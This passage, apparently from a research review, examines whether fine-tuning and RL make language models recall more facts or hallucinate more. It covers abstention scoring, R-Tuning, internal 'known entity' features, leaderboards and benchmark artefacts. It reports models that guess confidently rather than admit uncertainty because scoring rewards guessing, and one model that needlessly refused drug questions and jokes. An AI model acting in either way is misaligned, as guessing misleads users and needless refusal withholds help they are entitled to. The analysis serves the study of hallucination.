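where recall means choosing the false statement. As a control, they did the same with false statements that the models made about questions outside the training set, which earned no reward.

Recall of the rewarded falsehoods rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 for the controls. On TriviaQA alone, it rose by 4.01 points, while recall of the controls fell by 0.13. Models learned the falsehoods they had retracted about as well as those they had not. Such statements appeared in between 27% and 46% of the reasoning sentences in the TriviaQA runs.

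The models also became less likely to reject their own falsehoods. When "None of the above" was the correct option, they chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward than before. The controls showed no consistent change. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common precaution in RL, reduced memorisation on QuALITY by only about half a point. A second epoch of training didn't remove the falsehoods.

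The effect was strongest for the hardest training questions. GRPO gives a rare correct answer a large positive score, and when the model reasons first, that score also reinforces any false statements in its reasoning. The questions that brought out the most knowledge in Yang and colleagues' direct-answer training may therefore be the riskiest for a model that reasons. Their models avoided this problem because they answered without writing any reasoning.

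Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that, because the test was multiple-choice, it isn't clear how often the memorised falsehoods would appear in ordinary answers. They also found that the probability the models gave to the false statements rose sharply after the reward and stayed higher, which makes the multiple-choice result more convincing. Accuracy on held-out TriviaQA questions rose by 3.2 points over two epochs, so the training improved the models' answers while strengthening some of their errors. One could compare these effects by asking open questions about the subjects of the earlier false statements, both to the trained models and to models trained on the same data without reasoning.

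## Whether more correct answers mean fewer false ones

Yang and colleagues told their models to answer every question with a name or phrase, and found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 10 points on the easier benchmarks. Because the models couldn't decline, false answers also fell by about 10 points. Chat models can decline, and most users would rather read "I don't know" than an invented date. A model that can decline can become more accurate while making just as many false claims, or more.

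### Which questions change

The identity *W* = *a* − *A* deals only in totals. To find out what tuning did, one has to follow each question from before tuning to after. The change in the share of questions answered falsely is

Δ*W* = (declined → wrong) + (right → wrong) − (wrong → right) − (wrong → declined),

where each bracket is the share of questions that made that move. Moves from declined to right don't appear. If a model used to decline a question and now recalls the answer, the user has gained a fact, but the number of false answers is the same as before.

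The table starts from the model in the earlier example and changes ten questions in different ways.

| Change to ten of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Declined → right | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Wrong → right | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Wrong → declined | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% |

The hallucination rate here is the share of false answers among questions the model did not answer correctly. If the model correctly answers ten questions it used to decline, the rate rises from 50% (30 of 60) to 60% (30 of 50), although the model makes no new false claims. A method that elicited stored facts perfectly, but only on questions the model used to decline, would therefore look harmful on this measure.

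Most studies of recall don't provide the data to fill in such a table. The models that Gekhman and colleagues tuned answered every test question, and Yang and colleagues' models were required to. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 30% to 46% correct on Natural Questions after reinforcement learning. Suppose that, if allowed to decline, it would have declined 40 of the 70 questions per hundred that it missed before training, and none afterwards. Its false answers would then have risen from 30 to 54 per hundred. If it had declined as readily after training as before, they would have fallen. The published accuracies are compatible with either outcome.

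The reward used in that training gave nothing for declining, which is a reason to take the bad case seriously.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong scoring

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to judge their models have this flaw too. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, answering scores *p* on average and declining scores 0. Guessing is therefore better on average whenever *p* is above 0. If two models store the same facts, the one that guesses when unsure will rank above the one that declines to answer.

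Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses on a scale, but its instructions may still lead to a lower score for admitting ignorance than for a passable answer that contains false claims. They conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

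The argument about scoring is a simple proof, but the claim that scoring explains why hallucination persists is less certain. SFT doesn't use right-or-wrong scores, yet Kang and colleagues showed that it can teach a model to guess without any benchmark. Scores can affect SFT indirectly, when developers train several versions and keep the most accurate. Developers can also resist the incentive, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which gave far fewer false answers than the slightly more accurate o4-mini.

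As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. Answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

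At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but this is a mistake, since 2 is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) If a model is 60% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to a threshold *t* of zero. Kang and colleagues' reward of 2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining is equivalent to a threshold of 60%.

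Some school examinations have long penalised wrong answers in this way. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the model's instructions. Without that information, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does make different trade-offs, and neither is better in general. When the penalty is stated, one model can be best at every penalty level, by answering less often and more reliably as the penalty rises. Researchers can check whether a model does this by asking the same questions with different penalties.

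The proposal works only if a model can estimate its confidence and act on the estimate. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

### Training a model to say that it is unsure

Instruction tuning can teach a model to decline to answer as well as to guess. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) changed the training data to teach models to decline.

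1. They put each training question to the base model once.
2. They compared its answer with the correct one. If the two matched, the question went into a "certain" set, and otherwise into an "uncertain" set.
3. They kept the correct answer to every question and added a follow-up asking whether the model was sure that it had answered accurately from its internal knowledge. The response was "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain one.
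4. They tuned the model on both sets for one pass through the data.

At test time, the model answers a question and then answers the follow-up question about whether it is sure. In a variant, the researchers replaced the answers to the uncertain questions with an expression of uncertainty. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses this stricter form, with "I don't know" as the target, on models that can read retrieved documents. It sets the target according to whether the model can answer with those documents, since a question it can't answer from memory may be easy with them.

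Zhang and colleagues tested three Llama-type models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, all now obsolete. They used ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. To calculate their main measure, average precision, they ranked each model's answers from most to least confident and averaged the share of right answers down the ranking. Average precision is high when the answers a model is most confident in are mostly right. The table covers questions from subject areas both in and outside the training data.

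| Model and test | Ordinary tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, ParaRel, trained areas | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| 3B, ParaRel, new areas | 68.4 | 69.4 |
| 3B, MMLU, trained areas | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| 3B, MMLU, new areas | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| 7B, ParaRel, trained areas | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| 7B, ParaRel, new areas | 78.1 | 74.6 |
| 7B, MMLU, trained areas | 58.2 | 59.1 |
| 7B, MMLU, new areas | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| 13B, ParaRel, trained areas | 94.0 | 94.4 |
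| 13B, ParaRel, new areas | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| 13B, MMLU, trained areas | 51.9 | 68.9 |
| 13B, MMLU, new areas | 67.4 | 77.4 |

R-Tuning did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, but only the largest model gained much. The two smaller ones gained about 0.1 points on average. The researchers take this as a sign that the method scales well. The largest model may also have gained more because ordinary tuning went badly for it. With ordinary tuning, it scored 14 points below the 7-billion-parameter model on ParaRel's new areas and 6 points below it on MMLU's trained areas.

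Average precision also depends on both a model's accuracy and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the confidence carries no information, average precision is roughly equal to accuracy, so a model can raise its score just by getting more answers right. Guessing gets a quarter of MMLU questions right, so the smallest model's scores of about 25 there suggest that it could neither answer better than chance nor give its right answers higher confidence.

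The researchers also tested unanswerable questions, which contradict common sense or involve made-up concepts. R-Tuning models refused 87% to 99% of these, compared with 1% to 35% for ordinarily tuned models and 2% to 28% for base models, even though the prompt told those models that they could refuse. The difference is large, but a model that refused every question would score 100%. Recognizing a nonsensical question is also a different skill from recognizing that one lacks knowledge of a real fact.

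### Uncertainty without an answer key

In a second version of the method, Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions without looking at the correct answers. They asked the base model each question ten times and calculated

*u* = −Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*),

where *p*(*a*) is the share of the ten responses that gave answer *a*. If the model says "Paris" nine times and "Lyon" once, *u* is about 0.33. Ten different answers give 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest *u* got the label "unsure".

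This version scored higher than the original in eight of the twelve comparisons. In all twelve, it also beat an ordinarily tuned model whose confidence the researchers measured by asking each test question ten times and counting how often the most common answer appeared. Surprisingly, training on labels worked better than measuring confidence directly at test time. The researchers tentatively suggest that learning to predict uncertainty changes the model's internal states in a way that helps with easy questions.

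The labels can be wrong in two ways. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its *u* is zero, so the question gets the label "sure". And because half of the questions always get the label "unsure", a model that can answer most of the training set correctly learns to express doubt about some of its correct answers. Wu and colleagues' later method, UNIT, is less crude because it labels single claims instead of whole answers.

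### What needless refusals cost

For models that either answer or decline, Zhang and colleagues define accuracy as the share of right answers among the questions a model answers. That measure leaves out right answers lost to refusal. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. After training, it declines 40 questions, 10 of which it would have got right. It now gives 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Accuracy on the questions it answers has risen from 50% to 67%, and it gives 30 fewer false answers, but it also gives 10 fewer correct ones.

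Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much harm a false answer does. The declined questions had a 25% chance of a right answer, so declining them is better if an answer must have more than a 25% chance of being right to be worth giving. The exchange would be bad for most purposes if the model had declined questions that it would usually get right. Becker and colleagues' model declined such questions about the drug Lovenox, and it also refused to tell jokes.

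Training a model to decline can work against elicitation. If the base model states a fact correctly in 30% of attempts, R-Tuning will probably label the question "unsure", because it checks only one answer per question, and the stricter variant will train the model to say "I don't know". Yet these partly accessible facts are the ones better training is most likely to bring out. Gekhman and colleagues found that tuning on such facts, with their answers, made models more reliable on similar ones. A developer who wants a model to recall more and also decline when it doesn't know would have to improve recall first, then identify what the model still can't answer.

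### Knowledge about its own knowledge

Supporters of elicitation can reasonably reply that if a model learns from a few thousand questions to decline others it has never seen, it must have some way of telling which ones it can answer. The training examples can't supply that, because they concern different facts. So the model probably had a signal of its own knowledge before tuning, and tuning taught it to act on that signal. On this view, instruction tuning can reduce false answers by eliciting this signal, even if it elicits no additional facts.

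Base models do have information about how likely an answer is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated. When it gave an option a probability of 70%, that option was right about 70% of the time. Calibration was worse after reinforcement learning, so later training can lose this information as well as use it.

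More direct evidence comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, who looked for the signal inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the base models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state down into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. For each feature they calculated

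*s* = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it),

and the reverse for features of unknown entities.

A few features in the middle layers separated known from unknown entities well for all four types of entity. One was active on "12 Angry Men" and another on the invented film "20 Angry Men". The features for unknown entities were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

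The researchers then turned to the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model and put 100 questions to it about unknown entities. They changed its internal state *x* by adding a multiple of a feature's direction *d*,

*x*(new) = *x* + *α* *d*.

Adding the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every question, and could make it decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing the "unknown" feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" feature reduced them slightly. The unaltered model declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but adding the "known" feature made it invent an answer.

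The researchers had found these features in the base model, using text from pretraining, but the features controlled refusals that only the chat model had learned to make. This is good evidence that tuning connected a new behaviour to an existing signal. It fits the report from Gemma 2's developers that they included examples of refusal in their recipe because these improved factuality.

The added feature was about twice as large as the model's whole internal state at that point, so the experiment shows what the feature can do at that strength, but not how much it normally does. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's chat version had training beyond SFT, so the experiment doesn't identify which stage made the connection.

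A model can also answer wrongly despite an internal signal that it is likely to be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues studied the questions that an earlier Gemma chat model answered rather than refused. One feature, active before the answer began, partly predicted whether the answer would be right. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would rank them correctly about 73% of the time. *Abstention geometry*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers three possible reasons why a model might not act on such a signal, including that training data contain few examples of people saying "I don't know" and that training on human preferences may favour any answer over none.

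### Declining by default

Anthropic's 2025 article *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a related mechanism in Claude: when asked a question, the model declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits that reluctance. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the inhibition comes from features that become active when the model recognises something it knows about, such as a familiar name.

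Hallucinations can occur when a model recognises a name but hasn't stored the particular fact asked for, because recognising the name switches off the refusal. This would explain why a model may decline a question about an obscure person and give a confident false answer about a famous one. The signal that Ferrando and colleagues found is therefore limited, since a model can recognise an entity without having stored every fact about it. A model that relies on recognition will be overconfident about obscure details of well-known subjects.

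The researchers traced part of the model's reluctance to answer to features that respond to the format of a conversation with an assistant. This suggests that training after the base model stage created the reluctance, though they studied a finished model and can't say which stage did so. A method that makes a model answer more readily might weaken this reluctance instead of improving recall. Accuracy would rise because the model would get some of the newly attempted questions right, but it would also give more false answers.

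### Accuracy and hallucination rates in 2026

AA-Omniscience is well suited to showing how far the rates of correct and false answers can diverge, because it records declined questions separately. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 open questions, which each model answers once, without tools.

The models with the highest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate have usually been different. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. In June, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can't have stored many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly. On the current leaderboard, LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, has the third-lowest rate,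 at 8%.

A model can be highly accurate and still rarely decline to answer when it doesn't know. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one of the three most accurate models on an earlier version of the test, answered 54% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* gives its hallucination rate as 91%. Together these figures imply that out of 100 questions, it got 54 right and about 42 wrong (91% of the other 46), and declined or partly answered only about 4.

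Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and revised others in October 2026, so scores from before and after that change aren't comparable. On the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and about 12% wrong. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), Carbon's rate is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Carbon therefore gives false answers to at most 4.2% of the remaining 55%, or about 2.3% of all questions.

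The confidence threshold helps in comparing the two. The table gives each model's points per 100 questions at different costs for a false answer.

| Cost of a false answer | Threshold | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79 | at least 45 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | at least 43 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | at least 38 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | at least 24 |

Fable scores higher when the penalty for a false answer is small, and Carbon scores clearly higher when the penalty is nine times the credit for a correct answer. The benchmark's own net score uses a penalty equal to that credit. These scores apply the penalties to answers the models had already given, and a model might decline more often if its prompt stated that a false answer would lose 9 points.

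Combining accuracy and hallucination rate in one index can lower a model's score when it gives more correct answers. In its general index of model ability, Artificial Analysis now gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination, meaning 100% minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. Fable misses about 21 questions in 100, of which 12 are wrong and 9 are declined or partly right. If it turned one declined question into a right answer, its accuracy would rise by 1 point, adding 0.10 to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12 of 21) to 60% (12 of 20), subtracting 0.14, so its overall score would fall. Correcting a false answer would improve both measures.

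### Why the leaderboard can't isolate instruction tuning

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the models differ in size, pretraining text and every later stage of training. Grok 4 was the most accurate model when the benchmark launched, and Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that this might be because xAI's models were larger and used more pretraining compute. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score because it hallucinated less. That may be because of examples of refusal in its SFT data, a penalty for errors in reinforcement learning, or something else that Anthropic hasn't published.

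Fable's accuracy also varies with how much reasoning the user allows (79%, 78% or 77%), with no change to its training. Later training stages can have a far larger effect than SFT on how often a model declines to answer. The official OLMo 3 model rarely declined to write a biography after SFT but often did after preference training. Someone who compared only the base and final models would attribute the change to tuning in general, though it came mostly from preference training.

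A comparison of a base model with its SFT version needs to separate three effects that a leaderboard score combines. Forcing both versions to answer every question shows whether the tuned one gets more right, by recall or by guessing. Comparing accuracy on the most confident half of each version's answers shows whether the tuned one is better at distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't. Letting both decline to answer shows how confident each must be before it answers. If the tuned version gave fewer false answers only in the last test, tuning would have reduced hallucination by making the model more cautious, not by helping it recall more facts.

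## Whether the gains hold across benchmarks and models

Developers usually obtain the published scores for a base model and its tuned version in different ways, so comparing them, the simplest way to judge whether tuning helped, can be misleading. Differences in prompts, grading and test questions can affect the scores more than the tuning does.

### Different prompts for the two versions

Developers usually give a base model worked examples before a question but ask a tuned model the question alone. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives scores for the base and tuned versions of both models on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Prompts for the base models included 25 worked examples before each question. The report mentions none for the tuned versions, which can answer with or without reasoning.

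| Model | Base, 25 examples | Tuned, no reasoning | Tuned, high effort | Tuned, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 30.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% | 34.1% |
| V4-Pro | 55.2% | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% |

Tuning lowered V4-Pro's accuracy by 10 points or raised it by 3, depending on which of the tuned model's scores is compared with the base model's. The scores without reasoning are the closest match, since the base models presumably answered directly. On those scores, tuning appears to have lowered accuracy in both models.

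The test conditions could account for much of that drop. The tuned models sampled their answers at a temperature of 1, so they sometimes gave an answer other than the most probable one. They could also decline to answer. If V4-Pro declined 20% of the questions when not reasoning, it got 56% of its attempts right and gave false answers to 35% of all questions. If it never declined, it gave false answers to 55%. The base model gave false answers to about 45% if it attempted every question, so the published scores are consistent with false answers falling or rising by 10 points. The tuned versions had also gone through RL and further training on their own outputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT.

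Changing the prompt can affect the results even more, without any change to the weights. Before training the tuned Llama 3.1 8B further, Yang and colleagues told it to answer SimpleQA questions with a name or phrase, and it got 5.4% right. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a paper on a Korean benchmark that also covers the English original, reports that the same model with the ordinary prompt got 1.7% right and 9.4% wrong, and declined to answer the other 89.0%. Requiring an answer therefore roughly tripled accuracy and increased false answers tenfold. The studies may have differed in other ways, such as grading, but those are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

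### Exact matching and long answers

Many of the older studies used exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if the whole answer matches a reference answer. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with human judgments of 1,200 responses from four instruction-tuned models. People judged 961 responses correct, but exact matching gave credit to only 22% of those. It accepted just one of the 239 responses that people rejected.

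The models had access to passages containing the answer, so their accuracy doesn't measure what they remember. But the grading problem came from how tuned models phrase their answers, and they phrase remembered answers in much the same way. Suppose a base model and its tuned version can both answer half of the questions correctly from memory. If worked examples get the base model to give every answer in the expected form, it scores 50%. The tuned model has the same knowledge but scores 11% if only 22% of its correct answers match that form.

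The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. Adlakha and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-2 7B scored 0.6% on Natural Questions by exact match, while a model trained on that dataset scored 46.6%. But the chat model scored higher on recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, by 59.3% to 54.5%. Recall can be too lenient where exact match is too strict, because a response can earn credit by denying the right answer or by listing it among several guesses.

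Exact matching has little effect on a model's score when worked examples in the prompt have taught it to answer briefly. *DeepSeek-V4* reports exact-match scores for its base models on MultiLoKo, a multilingual test, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on their successor, gives scores for the same models from a language model acting as judge. The smaller model scored 42.2% by exact match and 42.6% from the judge, and the larger one scored 51.1% and 50.9%. Exact matching therefore penalises chat models much more than well-prompted base models.

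Even a language model needs detailed rules to grade consistently. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) had the original SimpleQA grader mark the same responses ten times and examined those it marked least consistently. Many were long, hedged or approximately right. Under the revised rules, a response that lists several candidate answers counts as declined unless it settles on one, and numerical questions have a range of acceptable answers. Adding those ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. This 1.9-point increase is about as large as the average gain from SFT in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

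### Test questions that repeat training questions

Training on a benchmark's own questions can raise a model's score by teaching it the answers. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) compared 1,000 test questions from each of three benchmarks with its training questions. About a third of those from Natural Questions and TriviaQA had a close paraphrase in the training set. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" matched the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

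They then compared accuracy on three groups of test questions from Natural Questions: those with a paraphrase in the training set, those with only their answer in the training set, and those with neither.

| Model | All questions | Question recurs | Only the answer recurs | Neither recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
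| Nearest training question | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Search-based model (FiD) | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |

The third row shows a program that finds the most similar training question and copies its answer. It did as well as BART overall, so BART's overall score is almost no evidence of knowledge from pretraining. T5 provides better evidence because it got 9.4% right on questions where neither the question nor the answer appeared in the training set. The middle group, where only the answer appeared there, is harder to interpret because a model may recall the right answer from pretraining or choose a plausible one from those it saw in training.

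T5's accuracy fell from 36.6% to 9.4% partly because the questions were harder, since new answers tend to be rarer ones. The model that could search Wikipedia also did worse on them, but its accuracy fell by only a third, while T5's fell by three quarters. Most of T5's drop therefore probably comes from the lack of overlap with its training data.

Duplicates shared between the training and test questions are unlikely to explain Yang and colleagues' gains from RL, although some may have remained after filtering. Their filter for shared facts removed 9% of the Natural Questions test set and 5% of the TriviaQA test set, far less than the third that Lewis and colleagues found to be duplicated. Yang and colleagues may have trained on fewer questions, or their filter may have missed many paraphrases. But a model trained with SFT on the same questions should have memorised any remaining duplicates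 at least as well as one trained with RL, and SFT slightly lowered Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions.

For released chat models, outsiders usually can't check whether the instruction data overlap with a benchmark. Adlakha and colleagues note that the instruction data for Google's Flan-T5 include the training questions of Natural Questions. In a comparison of that model with its base version, anything it learned from those questions would be counted as a gain from instruction tuning.

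Choosing hard questions creates a different bias. When Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, they favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original benchmark, and two later Claude models scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. For the same reason, a tuned model would look worse beside its base version if its own mistakes had helped select the questions.

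### Seven tuned models and their base versions

The Hallucinations Leaderboard (Hong et al., 2024) avoided some of these problems by giving base and tuned models the same tests, with eight worked examples for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It concluded that tuning made models more faithful to a supplied text but not consistently more factual. Faithfulness rose in five of the seven pairs of models and factuality in four. The models are obsolete, but few later comparisons include so many pairs.

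That factuality score averages six tests, only three of which require a model to produce an answer from memory. The table shows exact-match accuracy on those three before and after tuning.

| Base model | Tuned version | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 Chat | 9% → 9% | 27% → 24% | 26% → 23% |
| Llama-2 7B | Vicuna | 9% → 56% | 27% → 21% | 26% → 24% |
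| Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 Chat | 9% → 10% | 32% → 27% | 31% → 26% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Instruct | 71% → 52% | 30% → 18% | 29% → 20% |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr | 71% → 64% | 30% → 25% | 29% → 24% |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 71% → 66% | 30% → 27% | 29% → 28% |
| Falcon 7B | Falcon Instruct | 59% → 39% | 22% → 14% | 22% → 15% |

All seven tuned models did worse than their base versions on Natural Questions and PopQA. The one large gain, Vicuna's on TriviaQA, is almost certainly an artefact. Llama-2, Vicuna's base model, scored 27% on Natural Questions but only 9% on TriviaQA. Its weights must store more of TriviaQA's answers than that, so it was probably giving them in a form that the grader rejected. The TriviaQA gain accounts for about 8 of the 11 points by which Vicuna's average factuality score rose.

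Exact matching may also explain much of the general decline, although the worked examples should have kept the tuned models' answers fairly short. Yeom and colleagues, whose grader accepted a right answer anywhere in the response, found instead that tuning raised accuracy in larger models, by about 2 points for Qwen2.5 72B and 7 for Llama 3.1 70B. The two studies differ in both grader and model size, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

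The measured gain from tuning also depends on which base checkpoint is used for comparison. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a second stage of pretraining, which used less than 2% of the total text, raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's average on open-ended questions from 68.5 to 71.3. Someone who compared a tuned model with the checkpoint from before this stage would credit tuning with this gain too.

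### Judging statements and recalling facts

Most tuned models did better on the leaderboard's other factuality tests, which include judging whether a statement is true. Llama-2 7B's accuracy on one set of true and false statements rose from 73% to 80% with chat tuning, while its accuracy on Natural Questions fell.

*Represented but misread* offers an explanation for this kind of gain. The paper tested six base models and their tuned versions on statements with and without a negation, such as "Paris is not the capital of Italy". In every model, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the internal states whether a statement was true. Several base models still judged the negated statements poorly, and tuning largely corrected their answers. This is elicitation, because the information was already in the model and tuning connected it to the answer. But judging a statement is easier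 than producing a name, so the result may not extend to open questions.

Tuning did not always improve judgements either. The same models became worse on average at telling whether a German text was written by a person or by AI. In a separate experiment, including 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news articles in the tuning data improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages the model then tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa.

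### Obscure subjects, long answers and conversations

On the leaderboard, the seven pairs lost an average of about 5 points on PopQA and 6 on Natural Questions. PopQA includes many obscure subjects, so one would expect larger losses there if tuning mainly damaged weakly stored facts. The averages show no sign of this, but PopQA also includes famous subjects, which the leaderboard doesn't report separately. RL's gains were more clearly limited, since it raised accuracy on three benchmarks but not on SimpleQA.

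Models also have more trouble declining questions about obscure facts. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked tuned models short questions about little-known artworks and research papers, and about ones that don't exist. The models declined more often when the item was invented and gave false answers more often when it was obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves just enough trace in the training text to encourage a guess. This is another reason to discount *R-Tuning*'s high refusal rates on invented concepts.

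It is an open question whether more accurate short answers lead to more accurate long ones, as Wei and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced SimpleQA. Results can also differ between tests of long answers. Preference training made OLMo 3's biographies more accurate but not its WildHalu answers. Becker and colleagues tested long answers too, but they compared tuned models only with one another, so their results don't show how much tuning changed the base model.

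Conversations add errors that have little to do with stored facts. HalluHard's main test has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite sources for its claims. Outside programming, Fan and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if the cited source is wrong or doesn't support it, so a true statement with a bad citation counts too. Without web search, the average hallucination rate was 54% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. With search, the rates fell to 38% and 30%.

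In the three subjects that required citations, the hallucination rate rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from a model's first response appeared again later, which suggests that the models relied on their own earlier mistakes. Better recall could prevent the first error, but it would not stop a model from repeating an error it had already made. In programming, the rate fell in later turns, apparently because the questions became narrower.

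Fan and colleagues tested only tuned models. A base model doesn't naturally take turns with a user, so it would be more practical to compare checkpoints from successive training stages, starting with SFT.

### Languages other than English

Few non-English tests have scores for the same model before and after tuning. *DeepSeek-V4* reports MultiLoKo only for its base models and a Chinese version of SimpleQA only for its tuned ones, so neither set of scores can be used to measure what tuning changed.

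Results for tuned models suggest that English benchmarks are a poor guide. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) tested models in several languages on general knowledge and on matters specific to each language. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B averaged 83% accuracy on the general questions and 23% on the language-specific ones.

| Tuned model | Questions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
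|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | general | 42% | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | language-specific | 10% | 32% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | general | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | language-specific | 19% | 17% | 64% |

Both models declined more of the language-specific questions, but not enough to offset the gaps in their knowledge. The larger model's false answers nearly tripled. It was more accurate than the smaller model on these questions but also gave more false answers.

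### The main training experiments

Few of the training experiments in earlier sections recorded how often a model declined to answer. The table lists the main experiments, with "not counted" where the published result doesn't separate declined answers from wrong ones.

| Study | Model | Starting point | Benchmark | Could it decline? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Bosma and colleagues | FLAN, 137B | base | TriviaQA | not counted | accuracy up 37 points without worked examples, 2 with them |
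| Gudibande and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, 13B | base | Natural Questions | not counted | down with broad data, up with targeted data |
| Ren and colleagues | Llama-2, Mistral | base | multiple-choice exams | no | unfamiliar correct answers worked worse than the model's own errors |
| Gekhman and colleagues | PaLM 2 | base | EntityQuestions | answered everything | down as the model learned unknown facts |
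| Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | base | EntityQuestions | not counted | learning new facts cost about 15 points on old ones |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 70B | base, then trained on articles | questions on 2023 films | not counted | up 3 to 5 points from later question training |
| Ye and colleagues | five Llama models | base | EntityQuestions | not counted | accuracy peaked at 240 examples |
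| Kang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | base | TriviaQA | yes, if trained to | declined unfamiliar questions instead of guessing |
| *R-Tuning* | Llama-type, 3B to 13B | base | ParaRel, MMLU | could say it was unsure | confidence became much more informative only in the largest |
| Becker and colleagues | Qwen 3 4B | base | Biography | yes | larger share of true claims, half as many true claims |
| Yang and colleagues | three models, 7B to 8B | already tuned | four short-answer tests | no | RL up about 10 points except on SimpleQA, SFT up 2 |
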